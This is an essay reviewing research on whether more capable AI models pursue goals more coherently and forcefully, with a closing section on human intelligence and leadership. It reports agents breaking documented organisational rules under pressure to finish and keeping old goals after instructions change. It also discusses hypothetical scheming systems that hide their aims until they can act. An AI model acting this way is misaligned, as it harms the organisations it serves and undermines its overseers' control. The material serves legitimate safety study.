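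The most robust finding is that a model's errors are more erratic on questions that take it more reasoning or more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or by the number of actions it took, and found this pattern in science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. For the questionnaires, though, they filtered the multiple-choice results to show only question sets with a noticeable trend. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They picked that example for its unusually high variance, but the answers don't look like those of a model with a settled wish to survive.

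This finding might only reflect difficulty, since models reason for longer about harder questions. One LessWrong commenter thought it trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes, and mistakes are variance. But mistakes aren't always variance, because a model can give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, as it might with a trick question. Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors were considerably more erratic in the half with longer reasoning.

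That comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but not for confusion on a particular attempt, which may itself make a model's reasoning longer. When Hägele and colleagues instead raised the amount of reasoning they allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the problem. They suspect that small deviations accumulate over a long attempt unless something corrects them, but they didn't test this. Averaging the answers of several attempts reduced the variance, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent acting in the world often can't do that, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

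Model size had a less clear effect. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by difficulty according to how long the largest model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence, so their remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. The larger models made fewer errors in both cases. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3. The LessWrong critique points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell on the other four groups of questions, and dismisses the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise.

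Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found a bigger problem with the trend on hard questions. The multiple-choice version of the score compares each attempt with a kind of average that puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, almost no bias is left, and nearly all the remaining error counts as variance. A model that answers every question correctly in eight attempts out of nine therefore gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight attempts out of nine gets 0.125. As models become more accurate, their scores will tend to rise even if they change their answers less often. Hägele and colleagues also tried a squared-error version and found similar trends, but it has much the same problem, since the two models would score about 0.89 and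 0.11.

Graham and colleagues then tried four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, even on the hardest fifth of the questions. The larger models were therefore steadier in the everyday sense, but this isn't evidence that they had steadier goals, since a model that knows the answer to a question will tend to repeat it.

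The reanalysis does less to weaken the finding about long reasoning. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so the quirk in the score should, if anything, have lowered the score on those questions. In the comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same question, accuracy hardly differed.

In the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, so they knew the intended goal exactly. A hand-written program moved downhill from 20,000 starting points in small equal steps, and models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters were trained to predict its next step. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points, so any mistake carried over into the next step. Larger models had less bias, meaning they ended up closer to the bottom on average,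 and less scatter, but the scatter shrank much more slowly. The researchers infer that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

That description fits the bowl experiment, but it's unclear what the experiment implies about AI systems with unintended goals. According to the LessWrong critique, the small models missed because they lacked the ability to follow the program, and they had no rival target. A child who always throws darts too low isn't aiming at the floor. If bias in this experiment is mostly lack of skill, its rapid fall shows that skill improved, which was not in dispute. The variance also measures something different here. The models always took the step they rated most likely, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at one task.

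### The argument over the word

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly criticises the original paper for calling its measure simply "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't organise its actions. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent while hardly ever being wrong, and the critic saw no reason to find such a model reassuring. By the same definition, a broken model that gives one fixed answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

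One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and accepted much of this. The author said that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The author also agreed that other kinds of coherence, which they hadn't studied, matter for AI safety, and that some of their writing overstated the implications. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract says that their failures do, and calls the measure "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

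They kept their main prediction, that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks they will seldom be pursuing a stable goal. In a separate reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had put together too hastily, but defended the paper. He thought the almost perfect model in the critic's example would be much better to have than one with consistent errors. He said that any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ from one run to the next. He also said that AI companies work very hard to reduce their systems' total error, but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. Since trends in small AI models have often continued in much larger ones, he trusts measurements like these more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

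The two sides also argued about how rare goal-pursuing systems are. Hägele and colleagues had written that systems that optimise for one fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems of the relevant mathematical kind. The critic replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which developers build all the time. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said he meant only that developers have to work to get any such property. But they do work to get this one, because customers will pay for AI systems that can stay on a task.

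Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether wrong answers on a test can stand in for wrong goals. The critic worried about a system that hides its real aim until it can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system's failures would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something nobody wanted. That is true once the system acts, but before then it would have every reason to answer test questions correctly. Correct answers add nothing to bias or variance, so these experiments could not have detected such a system.

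Another LessWrong commenter made a more promising argument for the paper. If AI systems tend to become very competent before they acquire the right goals, their failures should be consistent, because a competent system with the wrong goal would know what serves that goal and keep doing it. If we mostly see erratic failures, that is some reason to think AI systems aren't developing this way. But the commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. This seems about right, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from having a chance to seize power.

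### Which kind of coherence forceful pursuit needs

Part of the trouble is that "coherence" has at least three meanings in this debate, and capability affects them differently.

One kind of consistency is agreement across repeated attempts, which Hägele and colleagues measured, though only for errors. Inconsistent attempts don't always mean something is wrong with the agent. The best rock-paper-scissors player is unpredictable on purpose, and a man who orders a different sandwich every day may just not mind what he eats. Graham and colleagues describe a case like the sandwich one. Some researchers had inferred from forced choices about whom to save that models value the lives of different nationalities differently. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

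To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a sensible agent would have a definite view, such as whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. The standard OpenAI and Anthropic models, some of them much newer than those in the 2025 experiments, averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 means the same position every time and 2 means an even split between two. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions got the same position all 20 times. The models might be less consistent on a long task, or on questions that their developers hadn't in effect trained them to answer. Models that researchers had retrained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that even inconsistent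 errors come in at least three kinds, with different causes and remedies.

Coherence can also mean making few errors, especially over long tasks. In this sense, coherence does rise with capability, almost by definition, and finishing long tasks depends on it. One LessWrong commenter found the hot mess idea ridiculous because the AI industry is eager to build models that stay coherent for longer. Hägele and colleagues never denied that models are becoming more coherent in this sense, and were asking about the errors that remain.

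The third meaning is that an agent's parts and activities all serve one purpose. A commenter on the critique guessed that Google is less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is vastly more capable. Similarly, a student who learns some theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else she knows can solve more problems, but her knowledge is less unified than before. So an agent can become less unified as it becomes more capable, and this may happen quite often.

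For AI models, the evidence on this third kind is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whose work Graham and colleagues summarise, gave models thousands of choices between two options. They found that a single scale of preferences fitted the answers of larger models better, which suggests that larger models have more unified aims. But Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found that, at every level of capability, a model that prefers A to B often fails to prefer an improved version of A to B. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that the preferences a model states don't predict how it behaves on real tasks.

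Forceful pursuit mainly requires the third kind of coherence, and only for as long as the pursuit lasts. Suppose an agent picks a goal at random every morning, spends the day on it with all its ability, and lets no rule or setback stop it. Over a month it would score terribly on any measure of agreement across attempts, yet each day it would be about as forceful as an agent can be. An agent that always gives up at the first obstacle is perfectly consistent across attempts, but it isn't forceful.

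Consistency across attempts matters more for ambitious goals, because an agent with a goal that takes years has to keep pursuing it each time it resumes work. AI systems also often run as separate copies that may not remember what the others did, and if one copy hoards money while the next gives it away, neither will get far. Sohl-Dickstein's argument is strongest here. Nobody has shown that the erratic errors AI systems make on test questions are matched by erratic goals. If they are, erratic goals would limit how large a project an AI system could complete without anyone noticing, but would do much less to limit how hard it pushed within a single run.

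Even a real decline in coherence might not make an agent weaker. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in 2023 that an agent's effective ability to pursue a goal is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If its total ability grows fast enough, the agent can get more done even as that share falls. Google surely wastes a larger share of its employees' effort today than when it had only a few employees, but it is now much harder to compete with.

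## How hard AI models have been measured to try

A model can give the same answer every time without trying very hard to find it, so consistency doesn't measure effort. Researchers have studied effort more directly by giving models blocks to stack, fishing nets to fill, investment funds to manage and office jobs that nobody could finish without breaking the rules. They have not found that models try steadily harder as they become more capable. In simulated stock trading, newer models kept to an assigned goal better than an older, smaller one. But leading models of the same year differ greatly in how long they persist, and in one experiment pressure to finish a job doubled how often models broke a rule.

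### Effort on a small job

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of which those companies have since superseded. They measured how much of its ability each model used. Their goal-directedness score is 1 for an agent that uses all of its ability and 0 for one that acts at random. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height.

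Measuring again is therefore worthwhile. If two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each once will judge the shorter one to be taller about a third of the time. If it measures each block 16 times and averages the results, its typical error is a quarter as large, and it chooses wrongly only about 4% of the time.

To estimate what each model could do, the researchers asked it only to work out the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and compared its towers with the model's. In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it had to build those towers while the program replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. In the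 hardest version, it also had to measure the blocks. Each model did 30 runs for every combination of task and number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full effort, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. The researchers tested whether the models were losing track in a longer conversation, but this didn't explain the drop.

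Models' performance was only weakly related to how hard they tried. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower that someone else had planned, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to do the planning, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but still scored very highly for goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that more capable models don't automatically try harder. Eight models from three companies are too few to show much of a trend, and the two that tried hardest were among the newest.

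Thomas Kwa, an AI researcher, objected in a forum post headed *GDM paper* that the test was already too easy. By his reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%, which leaves later models so little room to improve that the test can't show whether effort keeps rising. He also pointed out that the method works only for tasks like stacking blocks, which split cleanly into parts and where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole. It wouldn't work for running a company. He suspected that scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards its own aims, would take a different kind of goal-directedness, with more reasoning about means and ends. These points seem right, and they make the block experiments more useful for showing that models can hold back than for ranking them.

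Telling a model to try harder helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than they thought it could. They tried this on only one model and one task.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five older models. When they described a task as meaningless or futile, the models wrote shorter answers, and another AI model rated those answers as showing less effort. Encouragement, guilt and the promise of $1,000 had mixed effects, but the threat of losing money raised effort more than the promise of gaining it in all but one model.

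The models also rated their own motivation from 0 to 100, giving low ratings to counting to a billion and high ratings to explaining computer code. The correlation between these ratings and judged effort was 0.31 when the model gave the rating before the task and 0.44 when it gave the rating afterwards, so the ratings account for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in effort. But the correlation may reflect ability more than motivation. Some of the tasks were things a language model can't do, such as physical actions. If a model gives a low rating to a task it is bad at, and then does it badly, the rating will appear to predict effort even if the model did its best.

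### Knowing when to stop

Persistence is easier to count than effort, but more persistence isn't always better. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a fishing game that other researchers had designed to study people who stick with goals for too long. In each of 300 rounds, the player sees offers of crab, octopus and fish, and accepts one. A net holds 33 units of a single kind of animal, and a full net earns a point. A player who switches to another kind loses everything in the net.

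Offers change from round to round, sometimes abruptly, so a good player must sometimes empty a half-full net. Suppose the net contains 18 units of crab, but the crab offers have fallen to 1 unit a round while the fish offers have risen to 11. Filling the rest of the net with crab would take 15 more rounds, while dumping the crab and filling the net with fish would take 3.

The persistence score measures how valuable switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. The researchers calculated the value of switching with a program that looks ahead through the possible choices. A perfect player scores 0. A positive score means the player keeps pursuing a goal for too long, and a negative score means it gives up too soon.

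| | Average persistence score | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 |

People persisted too long, and GPT-5 persisted even longer. It filled about two fewer nets than people did, probably because of this extra persistence, since it chose the best alternative about as often as they did when it switched (94% of the time, compared with 95%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's results weren't significantly different from people's on either measure. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to behave like a person, gave up too readily and filled about half as many nets as people did.

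Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it switched too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score. It switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. It also filled fewer nets than people did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all leading models in 2025, yet they ranged from about as stubborn as a person to almost immovable. Differences in general capability can't plausibly explain this spread. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain, because Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and a model that reasons little may not notice that the offers have changed. The human data were also public, so they may have been in Gemini's training data.

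Some behavior that looks persistent isn't directed at anything. In the study's main experiment, players chose which of six magic potions to brew and had to discover the recipes by trial and error. People mostly explored, although nobody paid them to learn the recipes. GPT-5.4, playing through a web page as the human participants had, chose one of the easier potions in 93% of rounds and got the recipe right in only 27%. It tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked.

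A more capable agent should be better at recognising a hopeless task, which would make it less persistent in some situations. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they lacked the means to complete. GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping but still carried on with 23.5% of these tasks, and open Qwen models (which anyone can download and run) carried on much more often. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the best at completing tasks that were possible. Depending on the model, an agent that carried on until it failed used between 2.3 and 5 times as much text as one that stopped early.

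Persistence and effort sometimes go together. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a 15-block tower, which fell partway through, and recorded whether the models started again. Except for the Gemini models, those that rebuilt most readily had also used the largest share of their ability on the other tasks.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents drift away from the goal they are given. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The available stocks were either profitable and dirty or clean and less profitable, so no agent could do both. Emails from clients and staff, along with news stories, then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ever ordering it to change.

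When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the stronger models drifted further from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini drifted by between 0.5 and 0.6. When the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", all four drifted very little. The stronger models were evidently able to stick to the goal, but they seem to have given more weight to everything else they read. The most effective messages appealed to their training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The drift may have been a reasonable response to those messages, since a human fund manager who had read client complaints for more than seven years might also conclude that the job had changed.

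A harder version tested whether agents could drop an instrumental goal once it had served its purpose. The agent's real goal was low emissions, but it first had to pursue profits until the fund had grown large enough. In all 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission stocks. But after the longest profit-seeking period, it largely failed to sell the high-emission stocks it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits.

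Agents seem to drift from their goals partly because they copy their earlier actions, even when those actions make no sense. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's record of its earlier actions with strings of nonsense, agents with longer records tended to drift more. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

They also warned against using the test to compare later frontier models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift in any of them after 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. These results may not reflect progress alone, since GPT-4o mini is small as well as old, and the instructions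 were even more explicit than in the earlier test.

The newer models did much worse when Menon and colleagues had them take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed badly for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued to stray from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

In another experiment, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts was much better at switching. So a model may keep to its goal under pressure because it understands what its user wants, or because it is repeating what it did before. The difference matters when the user changes the goal, because an agent acting out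 of habit will keep pursuing the old one.

Menon and colleagues add that resistance to goal drift could itself be dangerous. To deceive people over a long period, an AI system would have to keep that goal throughout, and they think current systems' poor record at this provides some protection.

### What pressure to finish does

Most of these tests let an agent persist without harming anyone. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three jobs they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to bring a collection of records below a size limit. The collection was still too large after the agent deleted everything it was allowed to, and the law required the company to keep the rest. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

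The researchers ran four models with and without extra pressure to finish. The pressure was a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, plus up to six reminders to keep going if it tried to stop early. The models broke rules in 29.2% of runs without the extra pressure and 58.3% with it. The only commercial model never broke a rule without the extra pressure, but did so in 27.1% of runs with it. Agents were under some pressure even in the runs without these additions, because the software that ran them already told them to keep working.

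The same team built *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with 97 scenarios in seven invented organisations, and ran 12 open models on it. In some runs the rule was in an internal document, and in others the user stated it when handing over the job.

| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken without pressure to finish | Rule broken with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
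| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When agents under pressure broke a rule stated in a document, they had already been shown the rule 98.3% of the time. In a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it 89% of the time, and it usually justified breaking it by citing what the user wanted.

Where the rule appeared affected the agents' behaviour more than the pressure to finish did. One likely reason is that developers train models to rank a user's instructions above text in documents, which protects against malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email. In these scenarios, though, the documents contained the organisation's legitimate rules. An agent that breaks them may therefore be too obedient to its user rather than strongly driven to finish the job for its own sake. This is just as harmful to the company that needed the records, but it requires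 a different remedy.

Pressure made the agents work harder, raising the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. In half of the runs where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before any reminder arrived, so the instructions it received at the start were enough to cause the violation. When Lee and colleagues sent an automated notice that didn't tell the agent to continue, it made almost no difference.

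A sceptical user can remove most of the effect of pressure. In the smaller study, the three open models broke the rules in 68.8% of runs when they worked alone under pressure. A user who expressed trust and told them to carry on barely changed this (65.3%). But the rate fell to 41.7% when the user kept asking "are you confident in what you just did? Why?", without mentioning the rule or suggesting that anything was wrong. That is close to the 38.9% that Lee and colleagues found without the added pressure.

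These percentages don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because the researchers made the jobs impossible to finish honestly and gave the agent nobody to ask for permission. Most office jobs aren't like that. The comparisons are more informative than the rates because they involve the same models and the same jobs.

Differences between models were much larger than the effect of pressure. When models were under pressure to finish and the rules were in documents, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1% of runs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Yet in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate of carrying on in one set of impossible tasks. So a model can be fairly ready to abandon a task it lacks the tools for, and still be very ready to break a rule when only that rule prevents it from finishing.

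### Capability, training or instructions

A new model may try harder than an old one because it is more capable, because its developer trained it on longer tasks, or because people gave it different instructions. Comparisons between generations of models usually don't separate these causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work for long periods often kept trying where earlier models had stopped. This is evidence that newer systems can be more persistent in practice, but the model was also capable enough to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture, so we can't tell how much of the change came from its training.

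Instructions are the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can run the same model with and without them, as Lee and colleagues did. They are also easy to overlook. An OpenAI guide from 2025 recommends telling a model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", and reports that this and a few other reminders improved the score on a test of software repair by nearly 20%. A company that adds these reminders when it adopts a new model will see both better results and more persistence, and may well attribute both to the model.

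Capability is harder to isolate because it affects what an agent manages to do as well as what it tries to do. Suppose two models each attempt a forbidden shortcut in half of their runs. The weaker one succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%. Counting only completed violations would give rates of 10% for the weaker model and 45% for the stronger one, although they were equally willing. Something similar happened in *Unfinished-Bench*, where the small model gpt-oss-20b often didn't use its work tools at all, so it left some rules unbroken only because it wasn't doing the job.

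Inability can also look like lack of effort. Arghal and colleagues found that even leading models wander back and forth when they have to cross a grid they can see only part of.

To isolate the effect of long-task training, researchers would need two copies of one model, only one of which had trained on long tasks. Since the training would probably also make that copy more capable, they would have to compare each copy with its own best performance, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks. None of the studies here includes this full comparison, and Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training.

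Some evidence suggests that a model's persistence can be fairly fixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two unnamed models, partly on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Under the standard instructions, one model abandoned more than 40% of its runs, with statements such as "Okay, I officially give up." The other almost never gave up, whether or not it was succeeding. Rewriting the instructions made the first model slightly more persistent and hardly changed the second.

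## Whether more intelligent people are more driven

Researchers have measured far more people than AI models, and have followed some people for decades. If greater intelligence made an agent more forceful, we might expect the most intelligent people to be unusually likely to want power and to have it. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, have argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. LeCun adds that the most intelligent people mostly don't want to lead.

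The data on leaders support a weaker claim, that cleverer people are somewhat more likely to end up in charge, though most people in charge aren't exceptionally clever. But having power doesn't reliably show how much someone wanted it, and even the cleverest people may tell us little about how an agent far more capable than any of us would behave.

### The argument for separating intelligence from dominance

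Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, treats intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and separates it from the source of the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In humans, he says, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. A machine that didn't evolve through natural selection needn't share those goals.

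In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance. The two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and the article suggests testosterone. Pinker made a similar point about humans to Big Think, giving women as an example of high intelligence without megalomania.

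These comparisons are good evidence that dominance can vary while intelligence stays about the same. LeCun made a bolder claim about the most intelligent people, telling TIME in *Yann LeCun* that they are not the ones who want to be leaders and that "it's quite the opposite, mostly". According to Business Insider, he also told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

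Einstein's lack of power doesn't show that he didn't want it, because he could have wanted it and failed to get it. LeCun's inference works only if anyone as clever as Einstein who wanted power would have got it. That assumption undercuts his reassurance about very intelligent machines, because it would suggest that they could get power if they wanted it. A lack of interest in dominating people also doesn't imply a lack of drive. Einstein was extremely persistent about physics, and spent most of a decade on general relativity.

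The journalist Billy Perrigo put a different objection to LeCun in an exchange he describes in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. Even if clever people seldom want to dominate, he said, the people with that urge are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that evolution gave humans the urge because we are a social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans have no such drive because it would be useless to them. Perrigo answered that this is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans aren't. (LeCun's example is also a little too neat, since his 2019 article mentions that male orangutans occasionally fight over females.)

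An agent can also seek power without enjoying it, because power is useful for many other goals. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew this argument. Pinker's essay does discuss an AI system that floods a town because its goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a set level. But he treats this as an elementary misunderstanding that a system clever enough to be dangerous would avoid. Such a system might understand why people object to the flood and still not care, and studies of who likes to dominate can't show whether it would care.

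### How intelligent leaders are

The broadest evidence comes from Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), who combined 151 samples from 96 sources in *Intelligence and leadership*. They found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they corrected for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples, as when everyone in a study has already passed the same entrance exam.

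If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also be the stronger leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership (0.27 squared), leaving the rest to temperament, family, luck and other factors. The correlation was weaker for written intelligence tests than for people's impressions of someone's intelligence, possibly because we tend to assume that leaders are clever.

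*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses Swedish military records to study men who went on to hold real power. The records include tests that nearly all Swedish men took at about 18, when military service was compulsory. The sample covers 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010.

The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83% of the men on the intelligence test, which is well above average but not rare. Men in the top 4% in intelligence were about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company, but they made up only about 17% of large-company chief executives.

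So LeCun is right that the people at the top are rarely the smartest, but he would be wrong to think that intelligence generally keeps people away from the top. A moderate positive correlation between intelligence and reaching the top produces this pattern. People of good ability far outnumber people of extraordinary ability, so most leaders will come from the larger group even if each extraordinary person has a better chance.

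Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied over 200,000 people who stood for Sweden's parliament or its municipal councils between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. It used military test scores for the men and an estimate of earning ability for both sexes. Ability rose at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians were also more able than their own brothers and sisters, so a privileged family can't be the whole explanation.

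Dal Bó and colleagues studied a stable democracy where voters say they care about competence and most councillors do the job in their spare time for little pay. They warn against extending their results to the rest of the world. The results could be very different in a country where politicians rise through violence or family connections.

The Swedish tests also come closer to measuring drive. A psychologist interviewed each man and gave him a higher score if he seemed persistent, independent, outgoing, emotionally stable, and willing to take initiative and responsibility. This interview score predicted who became a chief executive better than the intelligence test did. When Adams and colleagues combined the traits into one score, the interview got 58% of the weight, intelligence 31% and height 12%.

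Large-company chief executives also had higher interview scores than doctors, lawyers and engineers, but slightly lower intelligence scores. Apparently there are many intelligent men at every level of interview score. The interview doesn't measure forcefulness alone, because a calm, sociable man with modest aims would do well on it. But the comparison suggests that we would learn more about who will take charge by asking about temperament than by giving another intelligence test.

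### Wanting power and being able to get it

None of these figures measures how much anyone wanted to lead. In the selection of chief executives, an extra centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 IQ points. This is probably mainly because people are readier to follow or promote tall men, rather than because tall men have a greater desire to run companies. Intelligence could also help people get power without making them want it.

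It could also do the reverse. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the smartest people may not think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. If so, fewer clever people would become chief executives than have the ability to.

In the Swedish study, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them worked in management, and 3,610 of those ran smaller companies. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why these managers didn't reach the top, because they had chosen the sort of career that can lead there.

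That seems right, although a man can enjoy managing a warehouse without wanting to manage the whole firm. A simpler obstacle is the number of jobs. The 3,610 men running smaller companies outnumbered the large-company chief executives by about 25 to 1, so there were only about 150 chief executives of large companies. Even if all 18,000 managers had badly wanted one of those posts, fewer than 1 in 100 could have had it.

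Elections separate the two questions a little better, because everyone on the ballot has agreed to stand. The gap in ability between losing candidates and councillors must therefore come partly from who gets elected, and Dal Bó and colleagues find signs that parties promote their more able members. But parties rank their candidates, and someone who agreed to fill the last place on the list as a favour may not have wanted to win.

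Being very clever can even make it harder to lead. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had proposed in 1985. In its simplest form, people can follow a leader who is up to about 15 IQ points above them, but find anyone cleverer than that hard to understand. Meanwhile, people who are cleverer than the leader can criticise him. His influence depends on the share of the group just below him, who follow him, minus the share above him, who criticise:

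| Leader's IQ compared with group average | Followers | Critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 34% | 50% | −16 points |
| 18 points higher | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 30 points higher | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 45 points higher | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

A leader's followers outnumber his critics by the most when his IQ is about 18 points above the group's average. Above that, he loses followers faster than critics. Antonakis and colleagues expected the office staff in their study to average about 106, so the best IQ for their managers would be about 124.

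In one study, 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, took an intelligence test, and their subordinates, peers and bosses rated how they led. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, close to what the researchers had predicted. The ratings reflected opinions about leadership rather than results, so a very clever manager might have run the department well and still been rated poorly. They also don't show how much the managers wanted to lead.

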